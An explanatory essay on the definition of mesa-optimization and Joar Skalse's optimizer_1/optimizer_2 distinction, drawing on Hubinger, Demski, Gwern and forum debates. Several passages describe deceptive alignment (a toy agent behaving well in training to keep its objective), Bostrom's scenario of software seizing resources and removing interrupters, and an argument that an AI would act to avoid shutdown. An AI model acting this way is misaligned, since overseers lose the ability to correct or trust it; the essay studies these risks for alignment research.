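# Joar Skalse's "Two Senses of 'Optimizer'" and the Definition of Mesa-Optimization

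## The 2019 definition of a mesa-optimizer

A linear program solver is software that finds the best value of a formula under fixed constraints. People who write about artificial intelligence call it an optimizer, and they use the same word for a human being who keeps acting until the world is a certain way. In June 2019, five researchers published a theory of AI risk with "optimizer" as its central term, and the theory's implications depend on which sense is meant. One of the five, Joar Skalse, distinguished the two senses in a short post that August.

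The theory concerns machine learning, in which programmers choose an objective function and a model instead of writing out a system's behavior by hand. The objective function is a rule that scores every candidate. The model is usually a neural network, and its behavior depends on many adjustable numbers called parameters. Gradient descent repeatedly calculates which small change to each parameter would improve the score and makes those changes. In reinforcement learning, the model is an agent that acts in an environment, such as a game, and its score is the reward it receives for its actions. The agent's policy is the rule that maps its observations to actions.

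In computer science, "optimization algorithm" already meant a program that outputs an exact or approximate solution to a problem of maximizing or minimizing some objective function. Alex Flint gives this definition in the essay *The ground of optimization*. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) adopted a definition close to this one. It calls a system an optimizer if the system searches internally through a space of candidates for those that score high on an objective function "explicitly represented within the system".

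Under this definition, the system itself must go through candidates and compare them. The candidates may be outputs, policies, plans or strategies, and need not be physical actions. The standard the system uses to compare them must also exist somewhere inside it. Gradient descent qualifies as an optimizer because it searches through parameter settings, and so does a planning algorithm, because it searches through plans. A program that plays perfect tic-tac-toe from a short list of rules does not qualify, because it does not compare candidate moves.

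The requirement that the objective be "explicitly represented" is less clear than it sounds. In 2021 Daniel Filan, who hosts the AI safety research podcast AXRP, asked Evan Hubinger, who co-wrote the paper, about a hypothetical maze program written by a bad programmer. The program has a variable called "my_utility", which is the length of the path, and a function called "my_maximizer", which actually minimizes. It therefore finds short paths, although its labels suggest that it searches for long ones. Hubinger answered that the real objective is the negative of the one the label suggests. On this reading, the objective is whatever the search selects for, and an investigator who could read the labels but not the code would wrongly conclude that the program favors long paths.

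Hubinger and colleagues hold that whether a system is an optimizer depends on the algorithm it physically runs, and that no pattern of inputs and outputs is enough to make it one. For example, a bottle cap keeps water in the bottle and could be described as maximizing the amount of water that stays there, but it runs no optimization algorithm. The optimizer is the person who designed the cap by searching through possible tools for one that would hold the water in. They also distinguish a system's purpose, which is what some optimizer shaped it to do, from its goal, which is what the system itself optimizes for, if anything. Gradient descent gives an image classifier the purpose of achieving low error, but the classifier generally has no goal.

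### Two optimizers and their objectives

Gradient descent could nevertheless produce a network that does run a search. If a network learns to predict the results of several plans and act on the one with the best predicted result, there are two optimizers. "Risks from Learned Optimization" calls the training process the base optimizer and the network the mesa-optimizer. To illustrate what such a network might look like, it cites TreeQN, a reinforcement learning agent that runs a tree search through possible future states to help estimate how good its actions are. TreeQN's designers built the search in, whereas a mesa-optimizer would have acquired something similar through training alone.

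The prefix "mesa" is meant as the opposite of "meta". A meta-optimizer is one level above the base optimizer and tunes it, and a mesa-optimizer is one level below. The paper translates "mesa" as Greek for "below". A reader objected that the word means something nearer to "within", and Hubinger and colleagues changed the translation in the version on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research, but not in the paper itself. "Mesa-optimizer" refers to the whole trained network, though the term also invites the more serious misreading that it is a small agent formed somewhere inside the network. New planning doesn't always add another level. Filan asked on AXRP whether a person who plans to play Go, and then plans moves during the game, is a mesa-mesa-optimizer. Hubinger thought not, since the person is probably using the same machinery for both.

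Each optimizer has its own objective. The base objective is the criterion by which training selects a model; in reinforcement learning it is usually the expected total reward. The mesa-objective is the criterion by which the mesa-optimizer selects among its own possible outputs. Programmers specify the first and have no direct way to specify the second. Hubinger and colleagues put the relationship in two lines, on the simplifying assumption that the mesa-optimizer finds the best policy for its objective:

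θ* = argmax over θ of E[ O_base(π_θ) ]

π_θ = argmax over π of E[ O_mesa(π | θ) ]

Here θ stands for the network's parameters, π for a policy, and E for an expected value. In the first line, training selects the parameters whose policy scores highest on the base objective. In the second, the network selects the policy that scores highest on the mesa-objective. The mesa-objective affects the first line only through the policy, so any two mesa-objectives that lead to the same policy in training get the same score on the base objective. Most of the problems the paper raises stem from this fact.

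"Risks from Learned Optimization" also defines a behavioral objective, which is the objective a system appears to pursue, judging only by its behavior. The paper identifies this with the result of "perfect inverse reinforcement learning", an idealized version of inferring a reward function from what an agent does. Arguably everything has a behavioral objective, even a brick, because one can always write down an objective that gives 1 if the object does what it does and 0 otherwise, though such an objective is useless. The early text introduced the inverse reinforcement learning version with the words "more formally". A commenter on the forum objected that nobody knew what the perfect version would be, such as whether it would assume a flawless agent or how it would choose between reward functions that fit the data equally well. Vladimir Mikulik, a co-author of the paper, agreed, and later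 versions omit "more formally".

A system can have an obvious behavioral objective but no mesa-objective. Hubinger's example on AXRP was OpenAI Five, a group of agents that OpenAI trained to play the video game Dota 2 at roughly professional level. Anyone who watched them play would say that they were trying to win. Hubinger guessed that they consisted mostly of heuristics, which gradient descent had kept because they won games, with perhaps a little search and no coherent internal objective. He warned against concluding that a system must actually be trying to win because it looks like it is.

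### When the objectives come apart

"Risks from Learned Optimization" uses the example of an agent that learns to navigate mazes in which all the doors happen to be red. The base objective gives 1 for reaching a door and 0 otherwise. On these mazes, an objective that gives 1 for reaching something red and 0 otherwise produces exactly the same scores. The agent is then placed in mazes where the doors are blue and some red objects are not doors. If it goes to the blue doors, it is robustly aligned. If it goes just as reliably to the red objects, it is pseudo-aligned, because its mesa-objective agreed with the base objective on the training data but does not agree elsewhere. The agent could also get lost, but the paper treats competent pursuit of the red objects as more concerning. In that case, the agent's capabilities have carried over to the new mazes but the intended objective has not.

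The maze example shows only a difference in behavior. An agent following a crude rule such as "turn toward red" could go wrong in much the same way, so one would have to know that the agent searches before calling it a mesa-optimizer.

Hubinger and colleagues give other examples of how a system with the wrong objective can score well. A cleaning robot whose objective is the number of times it has swept a dusty floor will clean well until it gets the chance to scatter the dust and sweep again. A robot whose objective is the amount of dust in its vacuum cleaner will also clean well, until it comes across a potted plant and vacuums up the soil. A third robot's objective is to minimize the amount of stuff in existence. It cleans because it mistakenly models cleaning as destroying the dirt, and it would stop being useful once its model of the world improved.

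"Risks from Learned Optimization" uses evolution as a real example. To a first approximation, evolution selects organisms for inclusive genetic fitness, which is their success in passing on their genes. The paper describes plants as only carrying out heuristics that evolution selected in advance. Humans also search and plan, which lets them do things with no precedent in evolutionary history, such as building computers. But few people value the frequency of their genes in the population, and some decide not to have children. In the paper's terms, evolution is a base optimizer, human brains are mesa-optimizers, and their objectives differ.

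"Risks from Learned Optimization" presents the human example only as an "evocative analogy" and, to some extent, an existence proof, which seems the right weight to give it. Hubinger was more cautious on AXRP, where he called humans a "relatively non-central" example and warned that it is easy to go astray by thinking too much about them. Filan had pointed out that much of what he does is instinct, habit, or carrying out something already on the calendar. Hubinger replied that comparing all the options before every movement would take far too much computation, and that a person who sometimes searches through strategies, and picks heuristics that way, still counts as an optimizer.

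Inner alignment is the problem of making the mesa-objective match the base objective. Outer alignment is the problem of making the base objective match what the programmers want. Hubinger and colleagues think both problems need some solution if training produces mesa-optimizers, because a model trained on a perfect base objective might still pursue a different one. A developer who could reliably prevent mesa-optimizers would not face the inner alignment problem.

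The most alarming failure in "Risks from Learned Optimization" is deceptive alignment, in which a misaligned model behaves well during training so that training does not change its objective. The paper gives a toy example on a three-by-three grid, with five episodes, of which only the first two are training. The base objective is to reach corner A, and the mesa-objective is to reach corner B in as many episodes as possible. An agent that goes to B in the first episode is modified and goes to A from then on, so it reaches B only once. An agent that goes to A in both training episodes keeps its objective and can then go to B three times. The example assumes that the agent knows all this. In general, according to the paper, deceptive alignment requires an objective that extends across parameter updates, a model of the base objective and of the fact that training is selecting for it, and an expectation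 that the threat of modification will eventually end. The definition of an optimizer requires none of these. For example, a system that searches for the shortest path through one maze satisfies the definition even if its objective concerns only that maze and nothing later.

### Why the definition is about structure

"Risks from Learned Optimization" defines a mesa-optimizer by its internal workings because these help predict its behavior. After training, a model's outputs no longer depend on the base objective. A mesa-optimizer computes its outputs from its mesa-objective, so we should expect it to keep pursuing that objective in new conditions, even if the base objective would have rewarded something else.

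Hubinger gave a fuller account on AXRP. Two models can behave identically in training, one by searching for actions that serve an objective and the other by following a stock of heuristics, yet may behave very differently elsewhere. Which one training produces depends on its inductive biases, meaning its tendency to arrive at some solutions rather than others that fit the data equally well. Simpler solutions probably have an advantage. Estimating how likely training is to produce an optimizer therefore requires knowing what an optimizer looks like inside and how simple it is. Filan objected that gradient descent mostly selects on behavior and that researchers could say very little about the internals of networks, so behavior should be easier to predict. Hubinger granted both points but replied that they do not help, because the models in question behave the same on everything training can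 check.

Filan's harder case was an enormous lookup table that lists, for every situation, the action that a dangerous mesa-optimizer would have chosen. The table runs no search, so it is not an optimizer, yet it would do the same damage. Hubinger did not deny this. He replied that training is very unlikely to find such a table, because it would have to store the results of complex searches one by one, including results for situations that never came up in training, whereas a search procedure is compact. The defense is reasonable, but the definition now picks out a kind of dangerous system that Hubinger expects training to favor, instead of separating dangerous systems from harmless ones.

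A commenter on the forum version questioned the claim about prediction. An agent that does no search may keep seeking reward in unfamiliar conditions, as long as its learned estimates of which actions pay off still hold there. An agent that plans with a learned model of its environment may have a definite mesa-objective and still act in ways the objective does not predict, because the model makes no sense outside the training conditions. Mikulik conceded the second point. He argued that a description of the internals at least indicates where to expect a failure, which is where the evaluation of outcomes is no longer properly connected to the rest of the system, but he added that he was not convinced he was correct. The commenter's objection seems right against the strong form of the claim, since a mesa-objective predicts behavior in new conditions only if the search and the world model keep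 working there. "Risks from Learned Optimization" also assumes that search gives a system coherent objectives, and a footnote leaves open whether search is necessary or sufficient for that.

Hubinger and colleagues also acknowledge a larger gap, which is that there was "no general and precise definition" of an optimizer. They write that this, together with the difficulty of interpreting neural networks, would make it hard to evaluate whether a given model is a mesa-optimizer. The gap was also an obstacle to formal verification, the use of algorithms to check that a system has some stated property, because nobody had a formal specification of optimization to check against. When Filan asked on AXRP, two years after the paper, how often trained networks are mesa-optimizers, Hubinger said he had no idea but guessed that most were not. He explained that the definition depends on whether a network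 is really doing a search, which researchers could not yet determine by examining its internals.

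## Skalse's two senses, and whether one leads to the other

Joar Skalse's *Two senses of "optimizer"* (2019) distinguishes optimizer_1 from optimizer_2. An optimizer_1 solves a computational optimization problem by running an optimization algorithm. Examples include gradient descent, linear program solvers, and SAT solvers, which look for true-or-false values that make a logical formula true. An optimizer_2 reliably pushes its environment in a certain direction, as humans do. A reinforcement learning agent also does this, but only in the environment it runs in.

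The 2019 definition of a mesa-optimizer, which requires an internal search, describes an optimizer_1. A system that gathers resources or resists being switched off is acting on the world, which makes it an optimizer_2. It therefore takes a further argument to show that a network will steer the world because it is a mesa-optimizer. Skalse writes in an acknowledgement that he and his co-authors were aware of the difference while working on the 2019 paper, and that they were probably not the first people to notice it.

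Skalse proposed calling an optimizer_2 "consequentialist" or "goal-directed", and thought optimizer_1 needed no special word once people had seen the distinction. Abram Demski, who wrote *Selection vs Control*, commented that it draws the same distinction. A later post, *Thoughts on Dangerous Learned Optimization*, separates optimizing for a goal from running a search as part of some task, although its author was unsure whether this distinction was real.

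### Testing the two examples

Skalse argues that a system can be either kind of optimizer without being the other. The example of an optimizer_1 that is not an optimizer_2 is a linear program solver connected to a reinforcement learning environment.

Suppose the solver has to maximize 3x + 2y, subject to x + y ≤ 4, x ≤ 2 and x, y ≥ 0. The allowed points form a four-sided region, and the maximum lies at one of its corners. The formula equals 0 at (0, 0), 6 at (2, 0), 10 at (2, 2) and 8 at (0, 4), so the solver returns (2, 2). Now let the output control an agent in a long corridor, with x as the number of steps right and y as the number of steps left. The agent takes two steps each way and ends up where it began. If the formula were 2x + 3y, the solver would return (0, 4) and the agent would walk four steps left. Both answers depend only on the formula and the constraints, not on what is in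 the corridor.

Skalse allows an exception if someone does the connecting "in a particularly creative way". If there is a goal two cells to the right, a programmer could keep the same constraints and have the solver maximize x − y. The solver would return (2, 0), and the agent would walk to the goal. But the programmer would have supplied all the knowledge of the corridor.

The opposite example is a simple tabular agent, which stores a number for each action in each situation. Q-learning is a standard way to fill in the table. After taking action a in situation s, receiving reward r and arriving in situation s′, the agent updates one entry:

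Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ · max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here α sets the size of the adjustment, and the discount γ makes later rewards count for less. The maximum is over the actions a′ available in the new situation. For example, suppose an agent moves along a corridor of three cells, with γ set to 0.9. Reaching cell 3 gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode. If the agent steps left from cell 1, it hits a wall and stays in cell 1.

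In cell 2, a step right earns the reward at once, so its entry approaches 1. In cell 1, a step right leads to cell 2, where the best entry is 1, so its entry approaches 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. A step left from either cell puts the agent in cell 1, where the best entry is 0.9, so its entry approaches 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. An agent that always takes the action with the larger entry walks right from either cell to the goal.

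Skalse writes that such an agent runs no internal optimization algorithm. This conclusion holds even if choosing the larger entry in the table counts as search. Picking 0.9 over 0.81 means comparing two candidates by a stored score, which looks like a very small search. But once training is over, someone could replace the table with a list that has "right" for cell 1 and "right" for cell 2, and the agent would take the same walk without comparing anything.

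It is harder to deny that the learning rule is a search. Hubinger and colleagues count gradient descent as a search through parameters, and the table's entries are parameters too. Q-learning adjusts one entry at a time and never compares two whole tables, but gradient descent doesn't compare whole networks either. The example therefore works for the finished table, but not for the table together with the rule that updates it.

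The two also behave differently. If someone moves the reward to cell 1, the finished table keeps sending the agent to cell 3, where the reward used to be. An agent that is still learning and sometimes tries other moves will eventually head to cell 1 instead.

### Bostrom's unexplained step

Skalse wrote the post because some arguments about AI safety seem to shift from one sense of "optimizer" to the other. The main example comes from Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) and concerns tool AI, which supplies information and leaves the acting to people. *Superintelligence 16: Tool AIs*, the notes of an online reading group on the book, quotes the proposal by Holden Karnofsky that prompted much of the discussion. Karnofsky's model for tool AI was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one. A tool and an agent both first calculate which action would maximize some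 parameter. The tool then summarizes the result for a user, while the agent executes the action. Karnofsky thought the calculation could be separated from the step that follows it in most or all modern software.

Bostrom doubted that this would keep very capable software safe. In his argument, a programmer gives the software a formal criterion of success and leaves it to search for a solution. If its methods are sophisticated enough, the software also plans the search, deciding which areas to explore first, what data to gather and how to use its computing power. It looks for a plan that satisfies an internal criterion, such as a high probability of finding a solution in the time allowed. It might find a plan that begins with acquiring more computing resources and eliminating anyone who could interrupt. The longer quotation from Bostrom in Gwern's essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*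 continues with the software carrying out such a plan, which could cause an existential catastrophe.

Skalse accepts the first part, in which a powerful tool optimizes its own computation and so is a strong optimizer_1. By the end, however, the software is pursuing convergent instrumental goals, subgoals that help with almost any final goal, such as gaining resources. That makes it an optimizer_2, and Skalse finds this change unexplained. A program that only schedules its own processor time meets none of the conditions for the change. It would have to consider plans that include actions outside the computer and predict how those actions would affect its search, and something would have to carry out the chosen plan.

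The post goes a little further than that criticism. Skalse had seen no good argument that an optimizer_1 could unexpectedly turn into an optimizer_2 by becoming powerful enough, and could not think of one. In the comments Skalse was more careful, calling Bostrom's argument "inadequate as stated" but allowing that someone might patch it. Skalse also said the post had not really argued for or against the transition.

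One commenter tried to repair the argument. Suppose the software looks for the program that would produce an answer soonest, predicts how each candidate would perform, and runs the winner. The winner might make the computer's circuits emit radio waves, reach a nearby Wi-Fi router, hack a bank account and order faster hardware. The software would have changed the world to finish its calculation, without trying to put the solution into practice. Skalse replied that a superintelligent AI can contain an optimization algorithm that is not itself superintelligent and has no access to the AI's model of the world. The commenter then granted that the software would not affect the world in this way if it ranked programs by a fixed formula for running time, as complexity theorists do, instead of by actual speed.

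Bostrom's conclusion is plausible if the internal criterion refers to real time and real interruptions, and if the search can use a good model of the world. It has little support if the criterion is a count of computational steps.

Another commenter suggested that people believe in the jump because of the example of evolution, which went on as usual until humans suddenly reached the Moon. Skalse answered that evolution selects organisms for their ability to do the second kind of optimization, so it is unclear how far the example generalizes to a system that people have selected for the first kind.

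### Whether every solver already acts on the world

Some readers denied that there was a jump from optimizer_1 to optimizer_2 to explain, because a computer is a physical object and solving a problem means rearranging matter. *Embedded Agency* (2019) makes a related criticism of the leading theories of rational agency, which treat the agent as if it were outside its environment, made of different stuff, and able to interact with the world only in set ways. A commenter called Skalse's distinction "Cartesian" for this reason. On the commenter's view, a SAT solver is matter whose changes happen to correspond to the steps of an algorithm. It optimizes the matter it is in contact with, so every optimizer_1 is really an optimizer_2 behind guardrails, and the worry is that the guardrails will fail.

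Skalse had anticipated the objection and answered it by comparing two computers. One solves very large linear programs very quickly, while the other solves linear programs and also tries to prevent people from turning it off. Only the second optimizes the state of the computer it runs on. The first might be the better solver, so the difference is not a matter of power.

In the comments, someone else pointed out that running any program changes its surroundings somehow, but an optimizer_2 has to systematically bring about a particular state of them. For example, a solver warms its room but doesn't steer it toward any temperature. *Thoughts on safety in predictive learning* (2021) suggests a more exact test. Some consequences of a processing step occur entirely inside the algorithm, and would be the same if the computer were in a sealed bunker at the bottom of the ocean. Others pass through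 the outside world. The essay calls processing "4th-wall-breaking" if anticipated consequences of the second kind make any step more likely to happen, and "within-universe" if they don't. Resisting the off switch would fail this test, but warming the room as a side effect would not.

The embeddedness objection is right that a program can be safe as an algorithm and still dangerous as a physical machine, and Skalse accepted this. Skalse thought people should examine how "leaky" the distinction is in each case, while the commenter held that it always leaks to some degree. Even if it does, calling every optimizer_1 an optimizer_2 doesn't help tell the two computers apart. It also stretches the meaning of "environment" a long way. Another commenter had asked what the environment of a SAT solver would be, since the word has a formal meaning only in reinforcement learning, and the post does not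 define it for other systems.

### How a solver could come to steer

The best argument for the transition came from a commenter who agreed that an optimizer_1 won't generally rewrite itself into an optimizer_2, but pointed out that a training procedure such as gradient descent can rewrite it from the outside. The commenter thought it very likely that in many cases training would produce an optimizer_1 early on and an optimizer_2 later.

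This depends on what training rewards and doesn't require the solver to suddenly become ambitious. *Thoughts on safety in predictive learning* explains that planning ahead often earns more reward in reinforcement learning, so if a network acquires even a crude planner, gradient descent will probably improve it. Training doesn't reward a network for acting on the world if its score depends only on correct answers to a fixed set of problems.

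The same commenter matched Skalse's two senses to two of the failures in the 2019 paper. Pseudo-alignment needs only an optimizer_1, because every search procedure has an objective, which may be the wrong one. Deceptive alignment seems to need an optimizer_2. A mesa-optimizer that never steers anything could therefore still be misaligned and give systematically bad answers when conditions change.

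*Self-supervised learning & manipulative predictions* (2019) argues that a system trained to predict could begin choosing outputs for their effects if those outputs affect its later inputs, although prediction looks like a safer thing to train for. In self-supervised learning, engineers hide parts of a data file and train a system to fill them in. Suppose they ask the system to name a promising material for solar cells, then feed it journal articles about whatever it names. Its candidate answers are pyrite and hematite, and articles about pyrite tend to be implausible nonsense while those about hematite are clear. If the system chooses the answer that is most coherent when combined with the text it expects to follow, it may name hematite partly because of the articles to come.

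The commenter interstice found a mistake in this reasoning. If the answer "pyrite" always brings an article about pyrite, the strangeness of those articles is no evidence against the answer. Gradient descent would not train the system to manipulate its inputs either, because it adjusts the parameters toward what the system actually observed. It therefore discourages an output that is less accurate now, even if that output would make later predictions easier. The post's author agreed that the inference was illogical but thought that a system relying on rough heuristics might make it anyway, as humans do. The behavior would be a side effect of habits that training does reward, such as looking for patterns everywhere. This is possible, but it is a much weaker claim than saying that training pushes predictors toward manipulation.

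By 2021 the same author was less worried. *Thoughts on safety in predictive learning* treats the mistake as one of many reasoning errors that a system would probably learn to correct. It also notes that in most "predictive" training the system guesses something already fixed, such as the next word of an existing document, so the guess cannot change the answer.

That protection disappears if people act on the guesses without telling the system. Suppose investors secretly watch a system's predictions about stock prices and buy a stock when the system keeps predicting a rise, which pushes the price up. When the system predicts a fall, they do nothing, and the price often rises anyway, so the system gradually stops predicting falls. Its predictions now help push the market up, although it never searched for a way to do so.

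A commenter on the 2021 essay objected that training could produce a model that tries to affect the world, even if that behavior is not rewarded, because such a model is easy to specify. The author replied that a model that cannot plan in the real world would be simpler and would predict equally well. They did not settle whether the modeling and searching needed for good prediction already make a model able to plan this way, or whether that takes an additional ability.

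Rohin Shah, who summarized the post for an alignment research newsletter, suggested that the distinction depends on whether the optimizer has knowledge of its environment. If someone encoded the dynamics of the world as a logical formula and used an extremely powerful SAT solver to find actions that would achieve some goal, the solver would look like an optimizer_2. A commenter asked whether it would still be one if it found the plans but did not execute them. Shah then thought it was more like an optimizer_1, and that a solver that also acted would be both. Another commenter noted that a brute-force search can be arbitrarily strong without being an optimizer_2, although for some problems, evaluating a candidate might itself involve running an optimizer_2.

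A solver that only prints its plans can still influence the world through its readers, and how it does so depends on what it searches for. *Superintelligence 16: Tool AIs* compares two searches. The first looks for a plan that would produce many paperclips if you carried it out. The second looks for a string of words that would lead to many paperclips if the machine said it to you. The second search favors persuasive words, because your reaction is part of what it optimizes. The first can rank a plan highest even if it sounds too awful to follow. That plan may have harmful effects that you fail to notice, but the search did not select it for hiding them.

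A commenter called Viliam argued that the useful solvers will be the ones that steer the world. An AI that looks for a cure for cancer is more useful if it also considers pain, cost, side effects and public outrage. The more of the world it models, the more likely it is to model itself and work out that nobody will be cured if people turn it off too early. Viliam concluded that it would then act to protect itself. Skalse found it quite plausible that a system that outputs plans for achieving something in the world would be, or behave like, an optimizer_2, and saw no conflict between this and his post. Viliam's last step still needs support, because a system can represent that a shutdown would prevent the cure without choosing its outputs to prevent the shutdown.

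Gwern expects people to make the change themselves, because agents are worth more than tools. If a human overseer accounts for half the delay in a high-frequency trading system's decisions, no improvement to the algorithm can make the system more than twice as fast, so the firm has a strong incentive to remove the human. YouTube switched from a system that predicted the next video to a reinforcement learning method that accounts for the later effects of its recommendations. The lead author of that work called it the site's largest single launch improvement in two years. Gwern also argues that agents learn better, because they can choose which data to collect and how long to compute. Gwern's argument does not repair Bostrom's, because a company that replaces a predictor with an agent has built an optimizer_2 on purpose.

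Even Google Maps, Karnofsky's example of a tool, is a doubtful case. Gwern points out that drivers follow the routes it recommends, which changes the traffic, and that Google then collects data on that traffic. Google is doubtless also experimenting on users to increase usage, he adds. Gwern concludes that the service as a whole has become something like an agent with a hidden reward function. Yet the route-finding algorithm inside it could be exactly the optimizer_1 that Karnofsky described.

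## Does a mesa-optimizer have to search?

Every mesa-optimizer is a learned optimizer_1, so it has to search. But Hubinger and colleagues write in a footnote that "our worry is optimization in the direction of some coherent but unsafe objective", and they do not know whether a system has to search to have such an objective. If it does not, the definition leaves out some of the systems they were worried about.

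Their own paper offers a possible case when it states that a tabular model, which learns the correct output for each input separately, "will never be a mesa-optimizer". But Skalse's example of an optimizer_2 is a tabular agent, so a trained system can reliably steer its surroundings toward the wrong thing without being a mesa-optimizer. A table poses little threat because it has learned nothing about situations that weren't in its training. A neural network that has learned general rules of thumb is less limited, and the definition excludes it too if it runs no search.

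The commenter on *Two senses of "optimizer"* who matched the two senses to pseudo-alignment and deceptive alignment used "optimizer" for optimizer_1 and "agent" for something closer to optimizer_2. An agent, in this usage, is an optimizer that searches over its own possible actions. A SAT solver is only an optimizer, while a program that compares its possible chess moves and plays the best one is an agent. Someone else asked whether an agent in this sense is just a special case of optimizer_1. It is, so "agent" excludes any optimizer_2 that doesn't compare options, such as Skalse's tabular agent once a list of moves has replaced its table.

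### The case for requiring search

Hubinger has kept to the strict meaning. When Mikulik asked him whether he used "mesa-optimizer" for a system that literally searches or, more loosely, for anything that optimizes in the sense that a human does, Hubinger said he meant search. He would probably not count a "bag of heuristics" unless the heuristics guided a planning process.

An assumption about internal structure lets researchers reason about when training will produce such a system. Hubinger and colleagues do this with a toy model. Suppose that a task comes in N versions, each of which needs a completely different policy. Training has P bits of optimization power to spend, where one bit is enough to halve the set of remaining policies. Finding a learned algorithm that contributes x bits of its own whenever it runs costs f(x) bits. Training has to spread the rest over all N versions, so the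 total for each version is

(P − f(x)) / N + x

In the model, training picks the x that maximizes this total. For example, suppose P is 1,000 and f(x) is 100x. With 10 versions, the total is 100 − 9x, so the learned algorithm should do no optimization. With 1,000 versions, the total is 1 + 0.9x, so training should devote all of P to finding an algorithm that itself optimizes, which raises the total from 1 bit to 10.

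Hubinger and colleagues conclude that diverse environments favor mesa-optimizers, though they admit that the model makes many questionable assumptions. The formula supports a slightly broader conclusion, because the x bits cover anything the learned algorithm does at run time to narrow down the policies, whether or not it compares candidates.

Another idea in the paper depends more on structure. A penalty on long computations should discourage search, because training can work out useful heuristics in advance. The paper therefore conjectures that the smallest or shallowest logic circuit that solves a problem is never a mesa-optimizer. A definition based on behavior alone could not express this conjecture, because a larger circuit with the same outputs might be a mesa-optimizer.

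The main practical argument appears in the comments on Matthew Barnett's *Is the term mesa optimizer too narrow?* (2019), which criticizes the definition. One commenter suspected, but was unsure, that all the most worrying models do some sort of internal search, at least to the extent that humans do. If so, engineers could separate a model into pieces, either through its architecture or with tools that reveal its workings, which might help solve inner alignment. But if a dangerous network does not search, a tool built to find its stored objective may find nothing.

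### Selection and control

Abram Demski objected to the search requirement in June 2019, before Skalse's post. His *Selection vs Control* divides optimization into two clusters. A selection process can construct any candidate, get feedback on it and try another, and only the final output matters. Many standard optimization algorithms work this way. A control process gets only one path through the world. A heat-seeking missile, for example, cannot fly several routes and keep the best, and each adjustment it makes affects what it can do next.

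The difference matters for measuring optimization, which people had measured by how small a target a process hits within a space of possibilities. A selection process's output can easily be compared with a randomly chosen candidate. For the missile, the comparison requires deciding what it would have done otherwise, and the missile may not contain an explicit statement of its objective.

Demski goes through a series of cases, starting with a bottle cap, which has no meaningful sensors or actuators. A thermostat senses a temperature and corrects it. A plant is like a very complex thermostat with no apparent target represented inside it, yet it achieves complicated goals in complicated environments. A guided missile can use a simple model of the world to track its target, but it probably sets its course with formulas, so it would have no goal in the 2019 sense. A chess program has a control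 problem, because every move in the game counts, and it solves that problem with an internal search. Only the chess program satisfies the 2019 definition, but Demski thinks systems become agent-like somewhere earlier in the series.

Demski considers this nearly the same distinction as Skalse's, only a little broader, but the two classify some cases differently. A program that computes the peak of a parabola from the formula −b/2a solves an optimization problem, so it is arguably an optimizer_1, but it is not a selection process because it never tries a candidate. Demski counts evolution as a selection process, although it tests its candidates by letting them live and die in the world and is not solving a computational problem for anyone. Skalse's distinction concerns whether a system solves a problem or steers its environment, while Demski's concerns whether a process can try its options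 before committing to one. Demski also suggests that selection and control may be two ways of analyzing a system instead of two kinds of system. For example, a chess program looks like selection when someone studies its search, but like control when someone watches it play a match.

People still disagree about how to apply Demski's distinction between selection and control. Richard Ngo's *On Goal-Models* (2026) uses it to describe human ambitions. A chief executive can keep a company on course by control, but a high school student who wants to become one is too far from the goal and must first select among plans. Ngo suggests that the standards for selecting come from another control process, in which people keep adjusting their lives to fit an identity such as "I'm a good person". A commenter replied that the student's choice is also control in Demski's sense, because the student gets only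 one career. Learning half a dozen dances and asking a coach which is best is closer to selection. The commenter seems right about Demski's terms, but a student who imagines several careers and compares them is still searching. The 2019 definition can therefore apply to someone whose life as a whole is a control process.

Ngo's main proposal is also relevant to the definition's other requirement, an explicitly represented objective function. Ngo would describe goals as models of how an agent wants the world to be. For example, an architect may have a detailed idea of a great cathedral and constantly move toward it without being able to score every possible building, and so have a goal but perhaps no objective function.

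By 2021 Demski thought that the most useful definition of a mesa-optimizer would not require explicit search. *Gradations of Inner Alignment Obstacles* (2021) uses "mesa-controller" for any learned strategy that effectively steers toward an objective, including one that works like a thermostat or has memorized effective moves. Demski argues that a mesa-controller is as concerning as an equally effective system that searches, because the consequences are the same. If controllers turn out to be less dangerous, they are an easier case to guard against, which is no reason to leave them out of the definition.

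The boundary of search is also unclear. Demski describes a continuum that starts with brute-force search and runs through heuristic search to methods such as Newton's, which repeatedly improve a guess by exploiting the structure of the problem. Calculus, which finds a solution directly without iteration, is further along, and decision trees and lookup tables are at the far end. Demski would include them all.

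A natural objection is that it's not obvious why a controller would memorize highly effective strategies for an objective it wasn't trained on. Demski replies that a realistic controller would compress its strategies into something simpler than a table, and simple strategies can generalize in the wrong direction. A system could also store its knowledge of the goal separately from its knowledge of the world and combine the two without searching. Training could then raise its score by improving its knowledge of the world without ever correcting the goal, so deception could arise.

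On this account, the explicit objective may matter more than the search, a possibility Demski takes seriously. If a system has no explicit objective, one misaligned behavior gives little reason to expect others that serve the same wrong end. Demski still prefers the broader category as a description of what to prevent, but thinks it might be easier to build a successful theory around explicit objectives.

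Ngo objected that "mesa-controller" covers every highly competent policy, so people could just say "competent policy". Demski then proposed excluding totally myopic policies. A system that only answers the question in front of it isn't steering the world in any direction, even if its answers are misaligned. But Demski wasn't sure how to define "totally myopic", so the broader definition still depends on an unclear term.

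### Goals without search

Barnett objected that the definition excludes plain cases of inner alignment failure. In an environment called Chests and Keys, training rewards an agent for opening chests, and the agent needs keys to open them. Going to the nearest key is a good proxy for getting the reward, so a simple network could learn to do that, and to follow the wall when no key is in sight. If it later meets many keys and few chests, it may keep collecting keys it cannot use. It would still be competent, but at the wrong task. The network makes a comparison only at the end, when it picks the largest of its output values.

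Mikulik had called this one of the best environments anyone had suggested for showing pseudo-alignment, but pointed out that an inner alignment failure is not automatically an example of a mesa-optimizer. Barnett suggested comparing the trained agent with two hand-written ones, one built to collect keys and the other to open chests. If it behaved more like the key collector, that would be striking evidence of misalignment that didn't require looking inside the network. Rohin Shah asked why it should matter whether the agent searches, since the argument for risk depends only on its capabilities generalizing when its objective does not.

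Barnett preferred Hjalmar Wijk's term "malign generalization", which means that a system trained on one objective does something else in deployment, with results worse than total failure. The definition doesn't depend on how the system works inside, so it cannot exclude a dangerous system for having the wrong structure. It also gives no indication of which systems are likely to generalize this way.

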